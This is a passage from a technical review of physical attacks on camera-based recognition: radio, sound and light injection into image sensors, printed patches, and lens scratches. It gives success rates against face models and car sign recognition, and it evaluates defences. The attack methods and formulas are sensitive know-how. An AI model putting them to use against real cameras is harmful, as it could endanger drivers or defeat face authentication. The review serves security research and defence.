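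The check code can't catch a signal that enters before the sensor has turned its voltages into numbers, because the sensor then computes the code from data that are already false, and the code matches. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe such an attack, which creates coloured bands, in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*. The bands don't always harm recognition. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* reports that the precision of some detectors rose under this attack. Precision is the share of reported objects that are correct, and it can rise when a detector becomes more cautious and reports fewer objects.

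### Radio interference and seven face models

Fitzsimmons and Czajka, who also wrote *Ghost Attack*, ran the July 2026 test on face recognition. They held a wire loop on an unmodified phone or within 3 centimetres of it, and interference from the loop put faint vertical lines of changing colour into the phone's pictures. For each of the 50 people in their photographs, they recorded eight seconds of video with the interference and eight seconds without it.

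They then measured how often each of seven face models failed to match two frames of the same person. The table gives results at the strictest setting, where a model should wrongly match two different people once in every 1,000 comparisons.

| Model | Rejected without interference | Rejected with interference |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| SFace | 6.1% | 8.1% |
| GhostFaceNet | 6.0% | 8.4% |
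| buffalo_l | 0% | 0% |
| antelopev2 | 0% | 0% |
| VeriLook | 0% | 22.0% |
| DINOv3 | 0.7% | 100% |

Fitzsimmons and Czajka conclude that the attack succeeded against five of the seven models. The evidence is strong for only two of them: VeriLook, a commercial product, and DINOv3, a general vision network that Meta released in 2025. VeriLook failed in every frame for 11 of the 50 people and in none for the other 39.

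For VGG-Face, SFace and GhostFaceNet, the error rate rose by only 2 or 3 percentage points, while the results under attack varied by about 20 points. At a looser setting, GhostFaceNet made slightly fewer errors with the interference than without it. The researchers counted the attack on a person as successful if that person's error rate rose at all. With these three models, it rose for 52 to 58 per cent of people, but random variation alone could produce a rise for roughly half.

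The paper also reports that attacked faces often matched someone else. At the loosest setting, the rates were 96 per cent for VGG-Face and 88 per cent for SFace and GhostFaceNet. But this setting wrongly accepts 5 per cent of comparisons between different people. If those errors are independent, a person compared with 49 others would match at least one of them about 92 per cent of the time without any attack. The paper gives no rate for pictures without interference, so these results don't show that the radio signal helped anyone pass as another person.

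Both frames in each comparison came from the same video, so a frame with interference was compared only with other frames that had interference. A phone would compare it with a clean stored picture. That might make rejection more likely, since only one of the two pictures would have lines in it. The test of LED stripes had the same limitation.

Only buffalo_l and antelopev2 made no errors at any setting. Yet buffalo_l accepted the person on the tablet more often than any other model in *Ghost Attack*, so a model that resists one kind of false signal may still be vulnerable to another.

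Radio exposure limits would also constrain such an attack. Fitzsimmons and Czajka calculate that members of the public should stay about 64 centimetres from the loop, and people usually hold a phone closer than that to unlock it. The limit is an average over 30 minutes, so a brief attack might still comply.

### What changes when the signal isn't light

*Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* distinguishes attacks by whether the false signal enters before or after the part that does the sensing. Injected light enters before it. The photodiodes measure that light correctly, but the system mistakes it for light from the scene. Radio waves enter after the photodiodes, so the camera records light that never reached it. Sound makes a motion sensor report false movement, or shakes the camera itself. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* calls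 for a common language for all such attacks, because work on one kind of signal has often influenced work on another.

The way an attack enters the camera affects which protections are useful. An infrared-cut filter doesn't stop sound or radio waves. A global shutter prevents the bands caused by a pulsed laser, but every CCD has a global shutter and can still pick up false charge from radio waves. A global shutter shouldn't prevent GlitchHiker's stripes either, because the camera would still send the picture row by row.

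The main advantage of light over sound and radio waves is range. Yan and colleagues kept a laser on a moving car's camera from 40 to 80 metres away, while the live radio attacks on complete cameras worked within 30 centimetres. Ji and colleagues needed a stronger sound signal to produce the same false gyroscope reading from 1.1 metres as from 10 centimetres, and they did not test the full attack on a picture from 1.1 metres. However, a radio attack doesn't require a clear view of the lens. Radio waves can pass through a plastic housing, so an attacker could hide the antenna behind or beside the camera.

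Ji and colleagues suggest defending against sound by insulating the motion sensors and filtering out signals at frequencies that real camera movement wouldn't produce. Manufacturers already use shielding and grounding against radio waves to meet the rules on accidental interference. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* that shielding and grounding aren't enough against a deliberate attack. They propose monitoring the covered pixels at the edge of the sensor, which should stay dark whatever the camera is pointing at.

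## Comparison with printed and wearable attacks

Light, sound and radio attacks put a false signal into a camera while it is working, whereas a printed sticker on a road sign or a pair of patterned glasses has a pattern that the camera records correctly but that misleads the recognition software. In face recognition, researchers have studied accessories, stickers and make-up far more than light. Of the 40 papers that Wang, Zhou and colleagues surveyed, 30 used these methods and the other 10 manipulated light.

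### What light attacks have in common

Most light attacks rely on a difference between what a camera records and what people see. The difference may be in wavelength, timing or, with a narrow beam aimed at a lens, viewpoint. But attacks can also work with light that people can see, such as the patterns Nguyen and colleagues projected onto faces or the false traffic sign projected onto a building from a drone.

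Many attackers can also adjust only a few values. Zhou and colleagues had 21 for their infrared cap, and the user of a pulsed laser can adjust little more than the length, rate and strength of its pulses. Projectors are an exception. Even the coarse 32 by 32 pattern in *GhostImage* has 3,072 colour values, although blur and false colours limit how many are preserved in the picture.

The light has to reach the lens, but the attacker doesn't always need a clear view of the camera, because a lamp can shine on a face or sign in the camera's view. Daylight weakens almost all these attacks. Exposure time matters mainly when the light flickers. With a steady infrared lamp, doubling the exposure doubles the light collected from both the lamp and the room, so their ratio stays the same.

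Light usually leaves no trace at the scene once the attacker switches it off, so someone inspecting a road sign the next day would find nothing on it. But any recorded video still contains the false spots or stripes, and a strong laser can permanently damage a sensor. In the backdoor attack by Li and colleagues, the lamp's effect lasts because its stripes remain in the victim's enrolment photographs.

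Domeke and colleagues compare six kinds of light attack by what the attacker needs. Some require the attacker to study the particular camera, some to have a copy of the recognition model, and some to place a pattern exactly on an object. None of the six requires access to the camera or its computer. GhostStripe is a partial exception, because its targeted version needs a sensor on the camera's power cable.

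### How printed attacks work

A printed pattern replaces part of the picture, whereas injected light is added to what is already there. Wang, Zhou and colleagues write the printed case as

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p

where x is the original picture, p is the pattern, and M is 1 where the pattern covers the picture and 0 elsewhere. Black ink can therefore darken a bright surface. A lamp can only brighten it, unless the camera reacts by shortening its exposure.

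The best-known wearable is the pair of glasses that Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) described in *Accessorize to a Crime*. They computed a colour pattern for the frames, printed it and stuck it onto real glasses. The frames covered about 6.5 per cent of a 224-by-224-pixel face picture, or roughly 3,300 pixels. These pixels have nearly 10,000 colour values, compared with 21 values for the infrared cap.

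Three people wore the glasses indoors, and the researchers had white-box access to the face models. One man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88 per cent of pictures, while the least successful impersonations worked in about 16 per cent. So even with thousands of adjustable values, an attacker can't reliably impersonate every target.

The attacker can't choose all these values freely, because the pattern has to survive a printer and a camera. Wang, Zhou and colleagues describe three common ways of allowing for this during the search. One is a penalty for sudden changes between neighbouring pixels:

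TV(p) = Σ √( (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² )

The sum is small when each pixel resembles the ones to its right and below it. This favours smooth areas of colour, which are less conspicuous and easier for a camera to record than fine speckle.

Another penalty keeps the colours printable. For each pixel, the program multiplies the distances between the pixel's colour and every colour the printer can produce. If the pixel matches a printable colour, one distance is zero, so the product is zero and there is no penalty. The program also averages over simulated angles, distances and lighting, as Sayles and colleagues did for their LED stripes.

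Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) used a similar approach on road signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. A few black and white stickers on a stop sign made their classifier classify it as a speed-limit sign in every laboratory picture and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car. The stickers look much like ordinary vandalism, so a driver might see them without suspecting an attack.

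*AdvHat*, by Komkov and Petiushko (2019), puts a printed paper rectangle on the front of a hat to stop the face model ArcFace from recognising the wearer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues write that it also showed the earlier glasses were ineffective against the best face models of the time. Their text correctly describes the hat as a dodging attack, although their table lists it under impersonation.

The general term for such a print is an adversarial patch, a pattern in one small area that is meant to work whatever else is in the picture. Patches don't always perform the same in print as in image files. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) compared two designs for hiding cars from an overhead camera. The design that worked better in image files was generally weaker after printing.

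Range also limits printed patches. Those in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) hid people best at 1 to 1.5 metres. A car at 30 kilometres an hour covers 1.5 metres in less than a fifth of a second, so this result matters more for a camera at a door than for one on a car.

### Strengths and weaknesses of each kind

| | Light injection | Printed or worn pattern |
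|---|---|---|
| Freedom of design | 21 values for the infrared cap, thousands for a projector | Nearly 10,000 colour values for the glasses, within what a printer can reproduce |
| Choosing the error | Hard with a few spots or bands, easier with a projector | Easier, but success varies greatly between targets |
| Choosing the victim | Light aimed at a lens affects one camera | A sign with stickers affects every car that passes |
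| Visibility | Often invisible or faint, though people may see the equipment | Visible, but may pass for graffiti, fashion or make-up |
| Persistence | Ends when the attacker switches it off | Lasts until someone removes it |
| Power | Needs it throughout; one battery ran a cap LED for at least two hours | None |
| Lighting | Has to compete with daylight | Needs light to be seen, but very bright light can weaken it |
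| Knowledge | None for dazzling or simple bands, usually a copy of the model for a chosen error | Usually a copy of the model or of a similar one |
| Danger | Possible harm to the eyes and skin of the wearer or bystanders | No comparable risk to the wearer |

A print is less affected by changes in lighting than a lamp's light is, because it reflects a fixed share of the light that falls on it. If its white areas reflect 80 per cent and its black areas 10 per cent, the white is eight times as bright as the black at both noon and dusk. A lamp adds a fixed amount of light, so one that doubles the brightness of a patch of skin indoors raises it by only 10 per cent when the surrounding light is ten times as strong.

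Printed attacks also depend on lighting. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 30 kinds of printed patch under five light levels, from 3, 6 and 9 metres and from many angles. The patches became less effective as the light got brighter, possibly because glare from the paper or overexposure reduced the image contrast. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) describes light attacks as stealthy but often dependent on specific lighting, which is fair, but they differ from prints only in how much they depend on it.

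Wang, Zhou and colleagues consider disguises more practical. They rate stickers as cheap, simple and robust but easy to notice, and make-up as natural-looking but harder to apply. They rate infrared high on stealth, but also on complexity and cost. These ratings are their own judgments on a scale of low, medium and high, and they note that there is no accepted measure of how noticeable a physical attack is.

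Some of the ratings are debatable. The survey rates visible light low for working on systems whose inner workings the attacker doesn't know, yet the patterns that Nguyen and colleagues computed for FaceNet fooled a commercial system in 15 of 25 impersonation attempts. It rates infrared high on the same criterion. That rating makes sense for preventing face detection but not for impersonation, because impersonation with the infrared cap relied on an exact copy of the model.

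### Projected patterns and laser beams

*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) sorts physical attacks into printed patches and projections, and counts lasers and lamps as projections. Several attacks have features of both.

In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021) projected a computed pattern onto a stop sign. The pattern can be as detailed as a sticker, but the attacker can change it or switch it off, so it needn't affect every car. The attack succeeded up to 99 per cent of the time across a range of angles and distances, as long as the surroundings were not bright. The projection would fade in full sun, and drivers could see it.

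*Adversarial Laser Beam* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that needs much less control over the picture. A visible laser beam appears as a coloured line across an object, and the attacker can adjust only its colour, angle, position, width and strength. The beam made a classifier fail every time in an indoor test and about 77 per cent of the time outdoors. So few values could be enough partly because any wrong answer counted as a success. Far fewer beams would produce a specific wrong answer chosen by the attacker.

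### Stickers and scratches on the lens

An attacker who can touch the camera can put the pattern on the lens. Earlier researchers used a translucent printed sticker, which adds the same blurred marks to every picture that camera takes but affects no other camera. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) argues that anyone inspecting the lens would find such a sticker and would not mistake it for ordinary wear.

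One attack uses scratches on the lens or its protective cover. The scratches hardly affect the picture in most light, but when a bright, compact light such as a headlight shines through them, they scatter it into a long streak. The streak misleads software that estimates distance from a single picture.

He and colleagues describe each scratch as a straight line:

x · cos α + y · sin α = b

Here α sets the direction of the line and b its distance from the centre of the lens or cover. The attack uses two scratches, so it has only four adjustable values. The streak appears around the point on the scratch's line that lies closest to the light in the picture. As a car with its headlights on moves through the scene, the streak moves with it.

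The researchers measured the error in the estimated distance as

RE = (d_estimated − d_true) / d_true

and subtracted the error that the software made without the scratches. On recorded driving scenes with simulated streaks, the scratches made vehicles seem up to 32 per cent closer or 36 per cent farther away. If the software was otherwise accurate, a car 20 metres ahead would seem to be about 14 or 27 metres away. These are the largest shifts the paper reports, so they say little about a typical encounter.

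For the physical test, He and colleagues placed two cameras one above the other and scratched the cover of only one. The scratched camera's distance estimates differed from the clean camera's by much more than the normal fluctuation. The test had no independent measurement of the distance, so it shows how far the two estimates diverged but not how wrong either was.

Like a sticker, the scratches need no power and stay in place after the attacker leaves. They work only under certain conditions, as injected light does, but the attacker doesn't control when those conditions occur. They also require unattended access to the camera, which most light attacks don't need. The attacker uses no light source of their own, so the scratches fall outside light injection as defined here.

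### A printed patch that sound switches on

Most printed patches affect every vehicle that passes, so a test car could reveal one before the intended victim arrives. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes a patch that is meant to do nothing until sound disturbs a particular camera's stabiliser. The blur then turns the pattern into one that misleads the detector. L-HAWK later triggered a printed pattern in a similar way, using a laser stripe.

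The search has to make the patch succeed under blur and fail without it. For hiding an object, the main part of the score to minimise is

L = −log(1 − s₁) − λ · log(s₀)

where s₁ is the detector's confidence in the object when the picture is blurred, s₀ is its confidence when the picture is clear, and λ balances the two aims. The first term is small if the detector misses the object in the blurred picture. The second is small if it still finds the object in the clear one. Other terms keep the pattern smooth and make it resemble something harmless, such as a cartoon character.

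In simulation, the patch hid objects in 88.4 per cent of cases and created false ones in 91.9 per cent, averaged over three detectors. A case counted only if the patch also stayed inactive without the sound, a stricter test than most. Results varied widely between targets. With one classifier, the attack succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time when the target was "traffic light" and 0.04 per cent of the time when it was "trolleybus".

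Blur from ordinary driving seldom triggered the patch. Blur like that from a car moving at 40 to 60 kilometres an hour in poor light never triggered it in 500 simulated pictures. Blur from vibration triggered it in 1 per cent of cases on average, and in up to 10 per cent when the blur's direction was close to that of the intended trigger.

Zhu and colleagues also drove a small self-driving vehicle towards the printed patch, with a phone on the front as its camera. In the best 150 consecutive frames, the patch hid a real stop sign every time and created a false one in 86.4 per cent. Poltergeist's blur alone rarely created a stop sign. Here the patch supplies the colours and outline that the blur lacks, and the attacker uses sound to choose which vehicle to target. The range was about 6 metres, so the attacker's equipment had to be in the target car, on a vehicle close behind it or right beside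 the road.

*SLAP*, *Adversarial Laser Beam* and *TPatch* all used recognition models from before 2025, and no one seems to have published a retest on a current model.

### One video, several success rates

There seems to be no published test that compares a light attack with a printed one on the same camera, model and scene. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) compares only printed patches, but its procedure could also be used with a lamp or projector. The researchers filmed from a moving car as it approached a person with a sheet of paper on their chest. The detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, and failed completely when it carried the new patch. The researchers then repeated the drive with patches from rival methods, on the same road and in the same time window, and measured how long each one hid the person.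 In a test of a light attack, an unlit lamp could serve as the control.

Without a shared test, the way researchers count successes can matter more than the attack. Suppose a car films a sign for 15 seconds at 30 frames a second, and its software misreads the sign in 150 consecutive frames out of 450. The same video then gives very different results:

| How the researchers count | Result for this video |
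|---|---|
| Share of all frames, as for the stop-sign stickers | 33% |
| Best 150 consecutive frames, as for *TPatch* | 100% |
| At least one successful picture, as for faces under projected light | Success |
| Every frame until the car passes the sign | Failure |

The figure of over 70 per cent for the infrared cap is different again, since it comes from a simulation on pairs of photographs.

The choice of target also affects the figures, as with the preselected victims for the infrared cap and wrong answers for the LED stripes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues add that papers using the same measure still can't be compared fairly when lighting, distance, angle and background differ. They call for standard test conditions and shared image sets. Until those exist, a light attack with a rate of 70 per cent may be more effective than a printed attack with a rate of 85 per cent.

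### Printed signs and commercial cars

An attack that succeeds against a researcher's own copy of a model may not work on a product. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently misled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. The study tested only one system, so the result may not apply to other cars.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) recreated three published methods of hiding signs with stickers and tested them on four car models from 2023 and 2024. One of the methods, RP2, comes from the same line of work as Eykholt's stickers but targets detectors rather than classifiers. The researchers didn't know how the cars' software worked, so they computed each pattern using two public detectors and hoped it would transfer to the cars.

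They drove at 8 km/h towards stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits. These five pairings of car and sign, tested with three methods and two detectors, made 30 combinations, and they ran each one three times.

| Method | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
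|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Average or total | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Both successful patterns hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs, so that car was more vulnerable to them than the original papers suggest. FTE did best in its own paper, where it also fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars here.

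Three runs are too few to establish the success rate of any one combination, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. But the other 28 combinations failed in all 84 of their runs, which is strong evidence that these patterns rarely transfer to cars like these.

The paper estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too confident, because the estimate counts the sales of five brands when the researchers tested cars from only four, and it treats a single model as representative of everything a brand sells.

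### Cars that remember signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues found one likely reason for the failures. They showed a sign to a parked car for 1 to 3 seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position. Ordinary tracking software usually keeps an object in memory for less than 3 seconds.

This memory makes hiding a sign much harder, because the car needs to detect it only once. If the car has n separate chances to detect the sign, and the attack succeeds with probability q at each, then

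P(hide) = qⁿ

P(create) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If there are ten chances during an approach, an attack that hides the sign 90 per cent of the time at each chance hides it throughout only 35 per cent of approaches. An attack that creates a false sign only 10 per cent of the time at each chance succeeds at least once in 65 per cent of approaches. The gap may be smaller in practice because neighbouring frames are similar, so the chances are not fully independent. Even so, when Wang, Xie and colleagues rescored earlier attacks to account for this memory, some success rates fell from about 50 to 90 per cent to 6.6 per cent or less, even for attackers with white-box knowledge.

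Memory can't fully explain the failures, because all six attacks also failed on the one car of the four that didn't keep detected signs in memory. The patterns probably also failed to transfer from the public detectors to the car's own software. The low speed may have made hiding harder by giving the cars more time to detect the sign.

### Light attacks on products

None of the product tests of light attacks described earlier is equivalent to this study. Wang, Yao and colleagues tested one production car, the Tesla Model 3, and the Mobileye tests each covered one device. Domeke and colleagues tested eight camera systems but mainly measured changes in the picture rather than recognition errors. The effect differed greatly between cameras, so success on one product is a poor guide to success on another, as with printed attacks.

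Storing the signs a car detects would help some light attacks and hinder others. The drone that projected a false sign for a Mobileye system needed to show it only briefly, and a car that stores signs might keep responding after the projection ended. GhostStripe would have more difficulty, because the car might store the real sign before the attack started working. Even with the cable sensor, GhostStripe failed in more than half the frames when the sign first came into view.

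The spinning infrared display had the opposite pattern. Classifiers often misread the speed-limit sign from 10 metres or more but mostly read it correctly at 5 metres. A car that kept its first reading would store the wrong sign, while one that updated its reading would correct the mistake in time. Wang, Xie and colleagues hid the sign in their memory test but never swapped it for a different one, so their results don't show which reading these cars would keep.

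## Tests of defences

A car that waits for several matching readings before it acts has some protection against a brief false signal. Researchers have proposed further defences in the sensor, the processing that follows, the recognition model and across several sensors. Most tests of these defences are small, and few include ordinary lights that could cause false alarms.

### Changes to the camera

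Changing the camera can remove the weakness that an attack depends on, but each change deals with only some attacks.

| Change | What it should stop | What it leaves or only alters | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared-cut filter | Near-infrared light, unless it is very strong | Visible light, sound and radio waves | Poorer vision in low light |
| Global shutter | Bands from pulsed light | Bands become dazzling; steady light still works | Extra memory at the pixels |
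| Random row order | Continuous bands | The same light falls on scattered rows | A different readout, and probably jagged moving objects |
| Random timing | Patterns that must match the frame timing | Pulses still reach the sensor | New firmware; may upset software that expects steady timing |
| Single-shot HDR | Differences between successive exposures | Glare and dazzling | A different sensor |

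The infrared-cut filter gave the clearest result. It made the spinning infrared display of Kühr and colleagues disappear from the picture, and the classifiers' average confidence in the correct sign was about 93 per cent with the filter fitted. This defence works with any recognition model, but fitting filters to cars already on the road may not be feasible.

A filter weakens infrared light rather than removing all of it. If it lets through a share τ of the light, an attacker needs

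P_with = P_without / τ

to produce the same effect. A filter that passes 1 per cent raises the required power a hundredfold, which makes the lamp larger and more dangerous to people's eyes. Khan, Islam and Hasan write that car cameras have filters that block light above roughly 700 nanometres, whereas Zimmer and colleagues report that manufacturers often leave the filter out.

Attackers can also switch to visible light. Kühr and colleagues built a second spinning display with coloured LEDs and placed it in front of a stop sign. Blue, cyan and magenta circles caused the sign to be misread in every frame at distances from 5 to 20 metres, while red, green and yellow circles never caused a misreading at 5 metres. An infrared-cut filter would not block this display's light, but people could see it.

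A global shutter prevents bands, but the laser light still reaches the sensor. In the surveillance-camera example, the bands covered about 55 per cent of each picture. With a global shutter, pulses arriving at random moments would overlap the exposure in a share

(t_exp + t_on) · f = (0.0002 + 0.000533) × 750 ≈ 0.55

of pictures. About 55 per cent of pictures would therefore receive laser light across the whole sensor, and the rest would receive none.

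Dazzling is easier to detect than bands. Köhler and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that an alarm rates an attacked picture as more suspicious than a normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Alarms based on the change between frames scored 0.99 to 1 for dazzling, but only 0.61 to 0.80 for bands at one of the settings tested. A global shutter prevents bands, so it could make a simple alarm more useful, although a brief pulse might be fainter than the dazzling tested. Replacing the cameras in an existing system would cost much more than choosing global shutters at the start.

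Kühr, Hamad and colleagues list random readout among the proposed defences in *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). If a sensor reads its rows in random order, a pulse that would have lit 40 neighbouring rows lights 40 scattered ones. Software could then repair each damaged row using the clean rows above and below it. This would work less well against a heavy attack, because if the pulses light 55 per cent of the rows, a damaged row has clean neighbours on both sides only about 20 per cent of the time.

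Domeke and colleagues suggest shifting the start of each frame or set of exposures by a small random amount, but they did not test this. The shifts should disrupt GhostStripe, which has to keep its stripes on the sign. If rows start 30 microseconds apart, a shift of 3 milliseconds moves the stripes by 100 rows. The version of GhostStripe with a sensor on the camera's power cable might still follow the shifts. Random timing would probably be less effective against FLASH, the pulsed-light attack on HDR fusion. FLASH does not need exact synchronisation, because a long exposure is likely to catch some pulses whenever it starts.

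Domeke and colleagues don't expect FLASH to work on single-shot HDR sensors, which don't take successive exposures, but they did not test any. Turning HDR off is a poor substitute because many cameras don't allow it and the picture loses detail in difficult light.

### Rejecting a contaminated exposure

Software defences look for signs of an attack in the data the camera already collects. None of the experiments described below included an attacker who knew about the defence and adapted to it, and none of the papers reports that a manufacturer has adopted the method.

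Domeke and colleagues tested a program that checks each exposure before HDR fusion. It compares the exposure's brightness with normal or recent values and, if the difference is too large, discards the exposure or gives it almost no weight. For example, if the short and medium exposures both give an estimate of 5 units of light per millisecond and a pulse raises the long exposure's estimate to 8, an equally weighted average gives 6. Discarding the long exposure returns the estimate to 5.

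Commercial cameras don't give outsiders access to the separate exposures, so the researchers used their own HDR program and simulated night scenes. In 756 cases, they added false light to the longest of three exposures. The program rejected the contaminated exposure every time and never rejected a clean one. The median error in the finished picture's brightness fell from 60.46 to 12.60 per cent. The remaining error probably arose because rejecting the long exposure also removed real detail from the shadows.

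The perfect detection rate applies only to this kind of contamination. The program can reject at most one exposure, so an attacker who contaminated two could leave false light in the picture. If the program compared brightness with recent values, an attacker might also increase the light gradually until the false brightness seemed normal.

The false-alarm rate is equally limited as evidence, because the simulated clean scenes had no flickering lamps. An LED lamp on European mains electricity can flicker 100 times a second. One commercial HDR sensor uses exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. The longest would cover five flicker cycles and record the lamp's average brightness, while the shortest might catch only a bright or a dark moment. The exposures would then disagree without any attack. Domeke and colleagues acknowledge that sudden harmless changes in lighting could cause similar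 disagreements.

The prototype also added about 109 milliseconds to the processing of each set of exposures. A camera that produces 30 pictures a second has only 33 milliseconds for each one. A version built into the image signal processor could be much faster, but nobody seems to have tested one.

### Covered pixels

Many image sensors have a few columns of pixels under an opaque cover. The camera uses them to measure the signal its electronics produce in darkness, then subtracts that signal from the picture. Zhang and colleagues use the same pixels to detect radio interference, which can change the readings of both covered and uncovered pixels.

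The reading of a covered pixel is

K = n + δ

where n is ordinary noise and δ is what the radio signal adds. The system raises an alarm if K exceeds a threshold θ. If N(x) is the probability that the noise is no greater than x, a signal that affects r rows escapes detection with probability

P_escape = N(θ − δ)^r

For example, a signal with a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection in one row has only a 0.5 per cent chance of escaping it in all of 50 rows. The paper bases its claim of a "provable security guarantee" on this.

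The guarantee assumes that the rows are almost independent, and it does not cover false alarms. With δ = 0, the same formula gives the probability that a normal picture passes the check. One tested sensor has 1,944 rows. If each clean row stays below the threshold 99.9 per cent of the time, all of them stay below it in only 14 per cent of pictures, and the other 86 per cent cause false alarms. Preventing this requires a higher threshold, which lets weaker attacks through.

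In experiments on four sensors, a simple rule based on how much the covered pixels' readings varied achieved an AUC of 0.980 to 0.996. The equal error rate, where the share of attacks missed equals the share of normal pictures wrongly flagged, was between 0.9 and 4.2 per cent. The check took 0.135 milliseconds per picture on a Raspberry Pi, so it would hardly slow a camera down.

Even at an error rate of 2.7 per cent, the rate for one of the sensors, a camera taking 30 pictures a second would produce a false alarm about every 1.2 seconds. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the results of several pictures. They put the probability of missing an attack in 30 consecutive pictures at 0.027³⁰, which is practically zero. But this calculation treats the pictures as independent, and a signal weak enough to go undetected once would probably go undetected again.

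The researchers could not use the sensors' own covered pixels, so they covered ordinary ones with opaque material instead. They placed the antenna 5 to 20 centimetres away. At 20 centimetres the attack caused neither visible stripes nor a measurable change in the covered pixels. Normal readings were stable between 14 and 50 degrees Celsius, but the listed test conditions don't include everyday radio sources such as a nearby phone. Zhang and colleagues write that an unnamed leading sensor manufacturer confirmed that the method is feasible, though this is weaker evidence than a product that uses it.

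Covered pixels generally can't reveal a light attack. Injected light adds charge only to the pixels it reaches, so a covered pixel's reading is K = n with or without the attack. No threshold on these readings can detect the attack, and the AUC would be 0.5. For the same reason, ordinary glare doesn't cause false alarms. A very strong laser might be detectable if its light scattered under the edge of the cover or charge spilled over from saturated pixels nearby. An infrared spot on a face or coloured stripes on a road sign would be far too weak to do either.

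The method could still help someone investigate a striped picture. If the covered pixels were normal, the stripes would be more likely to have come from light than from radio interference.

### Detecting an attack in the picture

Köhler and colleagues added a small attack detector to existing recognition networks. Their early layers pick out edges and fine lines, including the edges of laser bands. The detector uses the output of the first layer to decide whether a frame contains bands, so it needs little extra computation.

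The researchers trained and tested it on driving video overlaid with bands from one surveillance camera. The table gives the errors in 3,560 test frames.

| Recognition network | Accuracy | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD with MobileNet v2 | 98.8% | 32 | 10 |
| SSD with Inception v2 | 99.5% | 18 | 0 |
| Faster R-CNN with Inception v2 | 99.6% | 7 | 9 |
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 | 99.0% | 25 | 11 |

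The detector's effect on processing time was too small to distinguish from normal variation, so Köhler and colleagues suggest that existing systems could receive it as a software update.

The accuracy may be lower with other cameras or live attacks. All the bands came from one camera, and Köhler and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations don't fully capture how a camera reacts to the laser. The paper describes splitting individual frames, rather than whole videos, between training and testing, so similar frames from the same drive may have appeared in both sets.

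False alarms could also be a problem. Even if all 3,560 frames had been clean, 11 false alarms would mean one about every 11 seconds at 30 frames a second. Dimmed LED lamps can cause real bands without an attack, and the paper reports no separate test of this case. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for fainter or less regular bands that escape detection but still disrupt recognition.

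For infrared attacks, Kühr and colleagues tested a simpler rule based on colour. The program finds areas where all three colour channels are almost at their maximum, then checks the surrounding pixels. It raises an alarm if very high values are more common in red and blue than in green, because infrared light appears magenta in this sensor's images.

In a test on more than 180,000 images, the rule caught between 55 and 99 per cent of attacks, depending on the display and the lighting. It caught 98.3 per cent with the 15-centimetre portable display, 66.3 per cent with a 10-centimetre one and 55.5 per cent with a 20-centimetre one. These figures don't show a consistent effect of size, although the paper says that detection becomes less reliable with smaller displays.

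The rule raised two false alarms in about 27,000 normal images, the number of frames in 15 minutes of video at 30 frames a second. But the normal images were of the same signs with the LEDs switched off, so they are a poor test of ordinary glare. Many lenses produce a purple fringe around headlights and street lamps, which could trigger the rule. An attacker might avoid detection by keeping the light too dim to saturate the sensor, though this would also weaken the attack. The rule would need adjusting for other sensors, since infrared doesn't appear magenta on all of them.

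A recognition model can also learn to give the right answer despite an attack, by training on attacked images. In adversarial training, the developer looks for model settings w that solve

min over w of E [ max over r of J(f(x + r), y) ]

Here y is the correct answer, J measures how far the model's output is from y, and E is an average over the training images. The inner step finds the most harmful change r that an attacker could make to image x, and the outer step adjusts the model to reduce the error that r causes.

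How well training protects a model depends on which image changes the developer includes. A model trained on simulated stripes may fail on real ones, just as L-HAWK's printed patterns worked much less often when the researchers left out realistic lens noise. Training also can't restore information that the light has erased, such as the colour of a traffic light under a saturated band. A useful test must also measure accuracy on normal images, as Zimmer and colleagues do, because a model that resists attacks may make more mistakes when there is no attack.

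### Checking other sensors and earlier frames

A laser aimed at one lens may miss another camera nearby. If only one of the two pictures contains bands, the system can detect a problem, but not necessarily which picture is correct. Köhler and colleagues consider extra cameras expensive and of little security benefit. Two similar cameras would both record an infrared pattern on a road sign. Pairing a camera that has an infrared-cut filter with one that doesn't might expose the pattern, but infrared reflections in ordinary scenes would also make their pictures differ.

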